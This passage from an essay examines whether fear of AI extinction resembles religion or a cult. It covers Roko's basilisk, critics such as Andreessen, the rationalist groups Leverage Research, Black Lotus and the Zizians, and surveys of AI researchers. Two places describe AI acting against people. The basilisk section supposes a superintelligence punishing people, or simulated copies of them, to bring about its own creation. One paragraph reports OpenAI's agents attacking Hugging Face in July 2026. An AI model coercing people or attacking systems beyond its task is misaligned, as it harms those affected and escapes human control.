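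The anthropologist Beth Singler studied texts and also did fieldwork, in person and online, among transhumanists and groups concerned with the Singularity. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary of her contribution to the symposium, she argued that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. That would help to explain why the same circles produce both, and why some people move from one to the other. Yudkowsky, for example, first tried to hasten superintelligence and later tried to prevent it, although he would attribute the change to an argument rather than to anxiety.

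Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, studied the optimists' manifestos in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She found that Altman, Amodei and Andreessen all announce that one age of history is giving way to the next, and that Andreessen writes in the form of a creed. But she thinks critics misuse the phrase "secular religion" when they use it to expose someone. She calls it "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people have placed their hopes for a better future. She makes the same point about Émile Torres, who moved from evangelical Christianity to New Atheism, then to transhumanism, and now claims to be an "ardent apostate" from it. She thinks the optimists try to use the same pull that drew Torres to these movements.

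### Story, function and stubbornness

A belief can resemble a religion in its story, in its role in people's lives, or in how people hold on to it whatever happens. Evidence for one resemblance is not evidence for the others, and nearly everything Geraci and Thelot found concerns the story.

According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres has acknowledged that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" left by the loss of a childhood faith. This is believable evidence that transhumanism can take the place of religion, but it comes from one person, and an unusual one, since Torres grew up among evangelicals who expected the end of the world. Someone who began to worry about AI after twenty years of building it may not have needed a substitute for religion. Brennan told the same reporter about going to parties where half the guests thought the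 other half were driving humanity extinct. Beliefs about AI clearly shape friendships in that scene, but the guests hardly share a creed about what to do.

Cegłowski claimed that the arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts, but he offered no evidence of anyone failing to change their mind. His better point was that enthusiasts gain credit with each other by proposing more outlandish ideas, because doing so shows the courage to follow a train of thought "all the way to the last station". If this is true, it is a fault in how the community forms its beliefs, and it would support premise 2 of the clustering argument even if nothing in those beliefs resembled Christianity.

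Defenders reply that other warnings have the same story. In 1939 a few physicists recognised a danger that could destroy cities and urged governments to act before it was too late. Climate scientists also describe a coming upheaval, who will suffer from it and how little time is left. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, compares claims by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Its author suspects that religious stories have biased the discussion of AI and led Toby Ord to overrate the danger from AI relative to climate change. Even on this sceptical view, climate scientists and evangelicals both warn of disaster, so the difference between them must lie in how they support their claims.

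Thelot draws a much larger conclusion from the story alone, arguing that the similarities indicate that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". By that reasoning, a government could have ignored the warnings about nuclear weapons too.

### Three polemical labels

In a part of his talk headed "Religion 2.0", Cegłowski said that the imagined AI has the attributes of God, since it knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or the Devil. He added that believers feel a need to act now and need money. Most of these points are about the story itself, and the remark about money would apply to any charity. His serious complaint came later in the talk, when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with any experiment people could perform at the time.

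Andreessen's version has had more political influence. Strict rules on AI could also cost him a great deal, given the investments of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. His firm then publicised it in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a conversation between two of its partners that also made the case for letting the free market decide the future of AI.

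Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, supports the charge of an "apocalypse cult" by copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserting AI in square brackets. The insertions weaken the comparison. In the definition, believers think that only dramatic events can change the world. Andreessen gives bans and airstrikes on data centres as the dramatic events, but he inserts "prevent AI" after "change the world", so he treats people who want to stop a transformation as if they were waiting for one. The definition also requires a purified world afterwards in which believers are rewarded. In Andreessen's version, AI is illegal in that world and the believers' only reward is being able to say they were right.

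He also argued that people who build AI while warning about it are boasting, and that others are paid to be frightened. Some of them do have such interests, but Coxon resigned from his job, which is the sort of action Andreessen told readers to watch for. Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough and promised to consider the arguments on their merits. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, thought Andreessen had broken that promise. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he pointed out that telling people they are in a cult doesn't answer whether it will.

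According to Religion News Service, Andreessen used the phrase "apocalypse cult" again in April 2026, on the day someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. He wrote that those who preach for such a cult are responsible for their followers' violence. The 20-year-old man charged in the attack had cited Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that only law could prevent extinction.

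In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Will Douglas Heaven (2025), an editor at MIT Technology Review, finds magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a desire for transcendence among people who believe in AGI. He considers the idea vague enough to survive failed predictions. He also thinks it draws enormous sums of money and much talent away from practical problems, distorts the real risks of technology, and serves the interests of the companies that promote it.

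The companies trying to build AGI tell investors about it openly, so Heaven's label of "conspiracy theory" makes more sense as a claim about how people hold the belief than as a claim about a secret plot. Andreessen used the same phrase two years earlier, when he called fear of AI "a conspiracy theory about math and code". The two men otherwise agree on very little, since Heaven's targets include the kind of company that Andreessen's firm funds.

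### Roko's basilisk

Almost every article that compares AI risk to religion mentions Roko's basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko, posted an argument about a future superintelligence that acts in humanity's best interests. The sooner it existed, the more lives it could save. It might therefore punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to build it, since the prospect of punishment would push people to help. If they had died in the meantime, it could punish simulated copies of them. The threat could only influence people who had heard the argument, so reading the post supposedly put a person in danger, which is why the argument is named after a mythical creature whose stare kills.

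The argument has an obvious flaw. Once the AI exists, it would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because punishing people can't make it exist any sooner. Roko therefore also had to assume that an agent may do well to stick to a predictable policy even when acting on it no longer achieves anything, an idea related to Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. And if people refuse to give in to such threats, the AI has no reason to adopt the policy. Roko's argument also shares a weakness with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who did help.

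Yudkowsky treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning knowledge that harms whoever has it, and banned discussion of it for five years. Singler's blog post *Dont read this post* (2016) quotes a notice from the time, which told users that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The notice also expressed hope that the post's ideas were false. Yudkowsky could therefore have banned the topic because some readers were getting upset, without believing that the AI would punish anyone. The encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk* reports that people later dismissed the accounts of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential, and few readers seem to have accepted the argument.

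Critics kept using the story because it has an all-powerful judge, punishment after death and a forbidden text, and because the ban made it far more memorable than the post alone would have been. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* quotes the journalist David Auerbach, who wrote in Slate that for believers the Singularity brings about "the machine equivalent of God itself". It also quotes Singler, who found it interesting that an explicitly secular community was adopting religious categories and stories. She developed this idea in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, which traces the argument's debt to older religious ones. There she treated the expectation of a Singularity with a will of its own as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who don't regard themselves as religious.

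The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further and presents the basilisk and Way of the Future, a church for the worship of AI, as "literal" examples of religious belief in technology. Way of the Future is a fair example, since its founder called it a church. The basilisk shows that one forum produced a theological-looking idea in 2010 and that the idea frightened some of its users. It is poor evidence about people who fear AI today, partly because anyone who believed the argument would hurry to build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone from building it.

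### Missing tests and moving dates

The more important charge is that nothing could prove the believers wrong. Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, and the answers depend on which belief is being tested.

No observation can refute the claim that superintelligence will arrive one day, because whoever makes it can always say that more time is needed. Bostrom's conjecture about technological completion has this defect. Kurzweil, however, expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, which anyone can check in 2030. The AI Futures Project also gave dates and described what should happen along the way, so its forecast will have failed if 2027 and the years after it pass with little change.

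Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim would be false if somebody built superintelligence by present methods and people survived, but nobody can run that test safely. The Panaceans' claim about their box was similarly hard to test, because the proof depended on bishops who never came. The Panaceans also sent thousands of people squares of linen to dip in water as a cure for all ills, asked them to report back, and kept a vast archive of the letters. Collecting evidence doesn't by itself make a belief scientific, because people must also be willing to let the results count against it.

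Unlike the Panaceans with their box, AI researchers can now test parts of their argument in advance on weaker systems. In 2016 Cegłowski could fairly say that nobody had a machine to test it on. In 2023 Andreessen was confident that AI "doesn't have goals" and would no more come alive than a toaster. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of behaviour that people worried about AI had predicted and that Andreessen's comparison with a toaster gave no reason to expect, so the two views differ about things that people can observe. The attack doesn't show that OpenAI's agents wanted anything in the way people do, let alone that their successors will kill everyone.

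Predicted dates for human-level AI keep being pushed back, which is an embarrassment for the field. Geraci (2024) notes in *Religion among Robots* that scientists, futurists and science fiction authors have been predicting its imminent arrival since the middle of the twentieth century. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious, and all those whose dates have passed were wrong.

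That list is less damaging than it looks. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so as long as people are around to check, every past prediction of it will have failed. This doesn't excuse most of the prophets, though, because they predicted events that people would have survived and noticed, such as the return of Jesus.

The reason a date moves also matters. Prophets whose predicted date has passed usually pick a later one. The LessWrong respondents moved their Singularity dates closer, long before the old ones had arrived, which looks like a response to evidence. A sceptic could reasonably wait to see whether the same people push their dates back as readily when progress is slower than they expected.

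Heaven's complaint is most convincing when applied to the term "AGI". The term has no agreed definition, so a company can announce that AGI has arrived or that it is still a few years off, whichever suits the company. Altman's shifting use of the term shows how easy this is. A forecaster who commits to a definition and a date can't do the same.

The optimists are at least as open to the charge. In October 2023 Andreessen published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he treats slowing AI down as a form of murder. He also looks forward to 50 billion people settling other planets, as Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) reports. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* calls the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress" and counts 113 uses of "we believe". The manifesto's list of patron saints begins with a founder of effective accelerationism,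 who describes his own movement as a "meta-religion".

Brennan, who dislikes sharing a label with Andreessen, told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative only in the way the internet was. If so, Andreessen isn't much of a millenarian, because he doesn't expect a total change. But in his 2023 essay he promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", calls the spread of AI a moral obligation, and imagines the economy growing into a "material utopia" if machines replace all human labour. He doesn't say when any of this will happen.

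## What a cult is, and which groups fit

When Andreessen called people who fear AI a cult, he supported the word with a definition of millenarianism, which concerns what people expect to happen. Most people use "cult" to describe how a group treats its members. A group can expect the end of the world without controlling whether its members leave or whom they marry, and the reverse is also true.

### Three senses of the word

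In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell described cults as small, loose groups that form around ideas which churches and scientists reject. They ask little of their members and seldom last long, but he argued that the social world they come from, which he called the cultic milieu, does last. It included magazines, lectures and meetings on subjects such as astrology, flying saucers and unorthodox medicine. People who came for one rejected idea met the others there, and because respectable people looked down on all of these ideas, those who held them tended to listen to each other. New cults formed in the milieu, and when one collapsed, its members drifted back.

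If people who fear AI belong to a milieu like this, the first two premises of the clustering argument follow fairly easily. Unusual beliefs would occur together because people pick them up in the same places, whatever the evidence for each one. But a cult in Campbell's sense makes few demands, so a person can belong without anyone controlling them.

Many sociologists of religion later stopped using the word "cult" because it had become an insult. They prefer "new religious movement", which means a religious group of recent origin outside the established traditions, whether or not it is harmful. The Panacea Society and Way of the Future, the church for the worship of AI, were both new religious movements.

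In ordinary speech a cult is a high-demand group, one that controls much of its members' time, relations and thinking. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton drew up the best-known criteria after interviewing 40 people who had been through "thought reform", the political re-education that the Chinese Communists forced on prisoners and students. His 1961 book lists eight signs of it:

- Milieu control: the group controls what members hear and whom they talk to.
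- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events so that they seem spontaneous or part of a higher plan.
- Demand for purity: members must meet an absolute standard and feel guilty when they fail.
- Confession: members expose their private thoughts and faults to the group.
- Sacred science: nobody may question the doctrine, which also claims to be scientific.
- Loaded language: stock phrases take the place of thinking.
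- Doctrine over person: when the doctrine contradicts a member's own experience, the doctrine wins.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides who deserves to exist, and outsiders may not.

The sociologist Janja Lalich spent about ten years in a Marxist-Leninist party in San Francisco. Her book *Bounded Choice* (2004) compares that party with Heaven's Gate. In 1997, 39 members of the group killed themselves near San Diego, hoping to board a spacecraft. Lalich looked for four things: a charismatic leader, a belief that promises total transformation, a system of rules, and pressure from other members. When all four are strong, she argued, members willingly do things that would have horrified them before they joined, because no other choice makes sense to them anymore.

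Neither Lifton's nor Lalich's criteria for a cult require a group's doctrine to be false, so a group with a true doctrine could meet all of them.

### From a reader to a household

A LessWrong reader may admire Yudkowsky and believe that the future of humanity is at stake, so two of Lalich's four features can be present. The other two are nearly absent, because nobody tells readers where to live or whom to see, and nobody notices if they stop reading. The forum's jargon is a mild case of loaded language, but so is medical jargon. Even the committed users who answered the 2024 census were divided over the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, despite Yudkowsky's arguments for it.

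An employee of an AI company is under more control, because the company, like most technology companies, sets the work, keeps secrets and often pays partly in shares that vest only after some years. But Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned the public, and more than 1,200 AI workers signed the July appeal for tools to slow AI down. A high-demand group would have made both the resignation and the appeal much harder. An employee who met their housemates, partner and therapist through the company would be in a different position.

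Small residential groups are the most likely to qualify as cults, but they vary a great deal. Brennan describes Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which aimed to recruit talented young people. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. In the mornings he told himself that the "lightcone", rationalist slang for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The community helped him learn skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Interviewees from the functional groups remembered things like learning to drive and helping someone immigrate. Brennan counts Benton House among the high-demand groups that turned out well, so a group can demand a lot of its members without harming them.

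The rationalist community as a whole has no membership list and nobody who can expel anyone. Yudkowsky is its most admired figure, but according to Brennan he has avoided running its houses and institutions, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. The community influences people through reputation, jobs and grants, but this is much weaker than the control exerted over the prisoners Lifton studied.

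The rationalist community fits Campbell's sense much better, because unorthodox ideas circulate in it, small groups form around some of them, and people move between the groups. Campbell's milieu was open to almost any idea, whereas most people who answer the LessWrong censuses think the supernatural is very unlikely to exist. The rationalist milieu is narrower and has strict rules about which strange ideas are acceptable, though those rules broke down in at least one of its groups.

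### Ten interviews by an insider

For the August 2025 study of these groups, which include Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians, Brennan interviewed ten people with links to them and also talked to people who knew the community in its early years. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Few journalists could have got such frank answers from people who are often hostile to outsiders.

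The same connections limit what the study can establish. People who left a group and then cut off all rationalists are hard to find through friends, and they may have had the worst experiences. The study draws on ten people from three or more groups, or about three per group. Most of them are anonymous, and Brennan withholds the names of several groups for privacy, so nobody else can check the estimate of perhaps half a dozen groups. Some of the unnamed groups seem to have done no harm beyond "bad takes". The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan says any account of life among them is speculative.

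### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent research organisation in the Bay Area, with a few dozen staff at its largest. Its many small teams worked on projects ranging from writing about the scope of human history to starting a cryptocurrency. Its central project was Connection Theory, a general theory of psychology meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Researchers drew diagrams of each other's minds, which they called charting. They also practised "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolves to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe.

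In Brennan's example of how this went wrong, someone annoyed with their partner for an afternoon might report not loving them, treat the report as a discovery, and end the relationship. This is close to Lifton's "doctrine over person", since the person trusted the technique over what they had felt for years. The long "debugging" sessions, some lasting six hours or more, resemble what he calls "confession".

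When Leverage's researchers noticed that Connection Theory didn't explain everything, they turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, and over time many came to regard the occult as a real way to manipulate the subconscious. To decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, people had to work around others' beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

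Campbell would have recognised how the researchers began with an unorthodox psychology and, by following what was available in the Bay Area, reached ideas that hardly anyone on LessWrong accepts.

Leverage meets Lalich's criteria only in part. Interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame, and that in the worst teams everybody was both victim and perpetrator. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake afterwards with panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. Dependence kept people there more than leadership did. Researchers lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and post. Some were helpless when they left. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't see what was happening in the others.

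Members of Leverage's healthier teams remember it differently, and some teams stayed more or less normal to the end. The wider community sometimes made matters worse. People from Leverage had to justify or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with outsiders who might have helped.

Fear of AI contributed indirectly to the harm. The researchers felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived, which Brennan connects with the community's conviction that the future of humanity is at stake. But the direct cause was the use of psychological techniques on people who had nowhere else to go.

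### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its size is uncertain, though one member ran a building team of a dozen people. The leader, Brent Dill, taught a metaphysical system based partly on the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*. He said the system would free people from social convention and let them take charge of their lives. It also gave him power over the other members, because he supposedly understood it best.

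Dill also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves about it. He said men's choices were mostly about getting sex, and women's about getting resources for their children. If somebody outside the camp was popular, he said whom they were exploiting. One interviewee thought this teaching did the most harm, more than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took years to trust people again. Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist" but mentions no criminal charge or conviction.

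Dill's way of handling critics comes close to Lifton's staged events. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill asked several others for their opinion. If three thought Dill was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent only the one who agreed to talk to the critic.

Even so, a member who had been stuck for years in a dead-end job told Brennan that Dill had been the first to see he could manage people. Another still treasures the time at camp when Dill was away. When Dill was there, Black Lotus fit the popular idea of a cult better than Leverage does.

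AI risk barely features in this story. Dill relied on consequentialism, the view that the results of an action decide whether it is right. He persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no amount of their time, money or emotional effort was therefore too much to spend on curing him. The same argument can be made for any cause with high enough stakes, and no cause has higher stakes than preventing extinction.

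### The Zizians

The Zizians are the only one of the three groups linked to killings. Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz and whom the authorities call the apparent leader. News reports name about nine people as members, two of whom are dead. *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), a January Associated Press story carried by WTOP News, described the Zizians as highly intelligent young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI.

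Brennan thinks another belief caused the harm. It came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. One idea in that field, which Roko's basilisk also relied on, is that following a predictable policy can benefit you even when a single act under it doesn't. If everyone knows that you never pay blackmailers, for example, nobody has a reason to blackmail you. The Zizians held an obscure version of this idea, that one should always escalate when threatened. Such a policy can only deter people who know about it and believe it will be followed. A landlord or a border agent who has never read the blog gets no warning, and the person who escalates has to go through with the fight.

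They also believed that one half of the brain can sleep while the other stays awake, and tried to do this through meditation. Brennan suspects that these practices made them less able to reason, and that isolation made the decision theory seem more plausible.

Six people have died in events that investigators connect with the group. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states in February 2026, and none of their cases had gone to trial. The table includes later developments.

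| Deaths | Whom prosecutors have charged | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | February 2026: repeated postponements, with hearings on Dao's competency; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Their daughter Michelle, with murder and conspiracy | June 2026: charged; she had already denied it |
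| Curtis Lind, California, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder, with killing him | February 2026: awaiting trial |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, with murdering Maland | September 2026: before trial; she has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

Nobody has charged LaSota over any of the deaths (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She faces federal charges of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, and has pleaded not guilty. She will represent herself, according to Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, quotes a handwritten order of 24 November 2026 that keeps her in jail as a flight risk and a danger. Ngo is openly hostile to the group, and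 an order refusing release before trial doesn't decide guilt.

The murder case against Michelle Zajko is circumstantial. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, as saying "We don't have a smoking gun" when he announced the case. He described video of two people arriving at her parents' house, one of whom said "Mom", and shell casings from her yard in Vermont that matched those at the scene. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that he also alleged she later listed mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind. Rouse said he didn't know who had acted with her, and investigators aren't sure who fired the shots.

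CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* reports that Zajko had denied the killings in a 20-page handwritten letter, which her lawyer released in April 2025. In a later court filing, she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. She also accused the authorities of arresting the group to stop them from clearing Youngblut. A lawyer for Daniel Blank, whom police arrested with Zajko and LaSota in Maryland, argued that a court shouldn't hold him just because of who he was with.

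Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors say she got out of the car and fired without warning. Law enforcement had said agents stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes a defence motion, which says agents had already established that the visa was valid. According to the motion, they decided more than thirty minutes into the stop to remove the pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling", and the shooting followed. The judge has said she is worried about how slowly the two sides are sharing evidence, according to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026).

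Brennan's study attributes the landlord's stabbing and the shootout to the group's decision theory. This explanation is plausible, because several Zizians had argued for escalation in writing years earlier, before there were any weapons. But it is still a hypothesis. No jury has decided who did what, and if the defence is right about Vermont, the agents had made a threatening situation worse before anyone fired.

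It is even harder to tell what part fear of AI played. The charges are for murder, conspiracy, assault, guns, drugs and trespassing, and none of these reports quotes a prosecutor citing fear of AI as a motive. An interviewee who knew the group told Brennan that the stakes of AI gave its members a story in which they mattered and could justify "weird stuff". The interviewee said the stakes also made small things seem enormous, so that an argument about the dishes could seem about as serious as a gunfight with the police.

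### Whether the beliefs did it

Scholars of abusive groups often treat the beliefs as excuses and attribute control to threats, lost sleep, isolation and a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs were the main cause. The strongest evidence for their view is the case of Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind for the group's reasons, her writing influenced him without anyone depriving him of sleep or isolating him.

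The interviewees may somewhat overstate the role of their beliefs. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, so they are likely to explain their own past by their ideas even when loneliness or exhaustion mattered more. The beliefs they blamed were a cynical view of human motives, an odd decision theory and Connection Theory. People can believe that AI may kill everyone without holding any of these.

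The other main finding is that groups that programmed, published papers or built a giant dome in the desert usually did well, while those that spent long hours on psychology and relations within the group did badly. One person, asked about daily life in a dysfunctional group, recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you meant to let your comrades down. Another gave "You leave the house regularly" as a way to tell that a project isn't a cult.

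Cause and effect could run the other way, since people in a group that is falling apart have more to discuss. The comparison inside Leverage is better evidence because the teams shared an employer. People there could tell that the team building a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams holding very long debugging sessions. But Leverage was reluctant to fire anyone and moved people who fit badly from team to team, so the troubled teams may also have started with more troubled people.

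Most members of the dysfunctional groups were vulnerable because of mental illness, trauma, unemployment or high Bay Area rents, and this made the groups' problems worse. A disproportionate number were transgender, and some of them had lost their families' support. Belief in AI risk adds to the pressure, because someone who thinks humanity is about to die out, and who lacks the skills or health to help, will try almost anything that promises to fix them. Brennan thinks this is one reason people sit through the ten-hour conversations.

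Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people from Leverage, gave a more general explanation. She said rationalists think society is badly wrong about things such as self-improving AI, and they distrust experts as well as religion, so they try to work things out for themselves. Some aren't clever enough to do it well, and others look for someone who seems clever enough. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities."

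Taylor had made a harsher charge in October 2021, after a former member of Leverage published an account of her time there. Taylor wrote on LessWrong that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI, where she had worked, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking. Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a separate circle of friends, and later said he had been wrong about part of that. Brennan is milder about the Center, saying that it sometimes blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy, but that it tested most techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

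If Taylor is right about deference, the number of rationalists who agree about AI overstates the evidence, because some of them are repeating a few people they trust. That would support premise 2 of the clustering argument even if nobody belonged to a cult. In the rationalists' favor, Brennan notes that they judged the COVID-19 pandemic well when many others were dismissing masks, and that their clearest successes have concerned events in the world, not human nature. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also concern events in the world, and people can correct them as results come in. There is much less opportunity to correct the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

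### How many cults would be too many?

One interviewee doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than anyone else and thought they might only be dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse and murder happen everywhere, and people talk about them more when a strange philosophy is attached. Testing this requires knowing how often such groups arise among comparable people.

Nobody knows how many rationalists there are. In Alexander's 2025 reader survey, about 780 people called themselves rationalists and another 2,600 said "sorta", and many others will not have taken part. If there are 10,000, half a dozen groups would be about one for every 1,700 people. At that rate, the Bay Area's nearly eight million residents would have formed more than 4,500 such groups, which is far more than seems likely.

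But most residents are children, pensioners or people with jobs and families, who rarely move into a shared house with fellow believers. The right comparison is with other young people who have left home for a cause. That comparison would also need an equally thorough search, since no one with ten close contacts has searched the region's churches and yoga studios and counted every small group with odd ideas. Leaving out the groups that did no evident harm might halve the figure.

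The killings are also hard to interpret. Two of the six dead were members who died in the confrontations, and members allegedly killed the other four. At the recent American rate of five or six homicides a year per 100,000 people, 10,000 average Americans would commit about eight in fifteen years. Rationalists are mostly educated professionals, who kill much less often than average, so four may still be high for them. But all four deaths involve the same circle of about nine people, which makes them statistically closer to one event than to four, and a rate can't be estimated from one event.

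The Bay Area also has a long record of such groups that had nothing to do with AI. Lalich's party was there in the 1970s. So was the Peoples Temple, before it moved to Guyana, where more than 900 people died in 1978. In June 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder of OneTaste, a San Francisco company that taught "orgasmic meditation", of conspiracy to commit forced labour. As examples of the same local fascination with the inner life, Brennan mentions the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the California coast, and Circling, a practice in which people talk at length about what is happening between them. None of these subcultures has a reliable headcount either.

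So the number of groups is some evidence that the rationalist community is riskier than an ordinary circle of friends, but very little evidence that it is riskier than other intense communities in the same place. To blame fear of AI in particular, a critic would have to show that rationalists who fear AI end up in such groups more often than those who don't, and nobody has published that comparison.

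### Violence by people who fear AI

People can act on a belief without belonging to any group. The man charged over the Molotov cocktail at Altman's home had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that said it was committed to nonviolence. A defendant's cited influence is weaker evidence of motive than a court finding, and an alleged threat is weaker still.

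The belief supplies part of an argument for violence, because someone who is certain that a company will kill everyone can describe an attack on its staff as self-defence. But the argument also requires the attack to make extinction less likely. On Yudkowsky's view it wouldn't, because other companies and countries would keep building AI. He therefore wants a law that binds all of them.

Most people who make this sort of mistake won't make it in public, where somebody could point out the missing step. Brennan advises rationalists to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. Brennan also recommends that the community start talking again about "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that a person should refuse to do however good the argument for doing them seems.

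## What AI researchers and the public believe

Few AI researchers have had any connection to Leverage Research or the Zizians. Defenders of belief in AI risk have argued since at least 2015 that many AI researchers share that belief.

In May 2015 Scott Alexander published a list of researchers who took the risk from AI seriously. He was replying to journalists who had noted that the best-known people worried about AI, such as Hawking and Musk, didn't work on it. His list included Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who helped to invent reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward. It also included Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Alexander chose the names himself, which is a weakness that MIRI's later list shared.

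In May 2023 researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The signatures showed that at least some of the field's leaders took the idea seriously. But the statement gives no date or probability, so people who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it.

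In Müller and Bostrom's 2016 survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom ran an institute that studied the risks of AI, so a sceptic had some reason to want a survey from someone else.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the best-known survey four times. She asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI. She also asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

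The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied. They removed replies from people they had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

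| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 figure in the last column comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes that gave extinction as an example.

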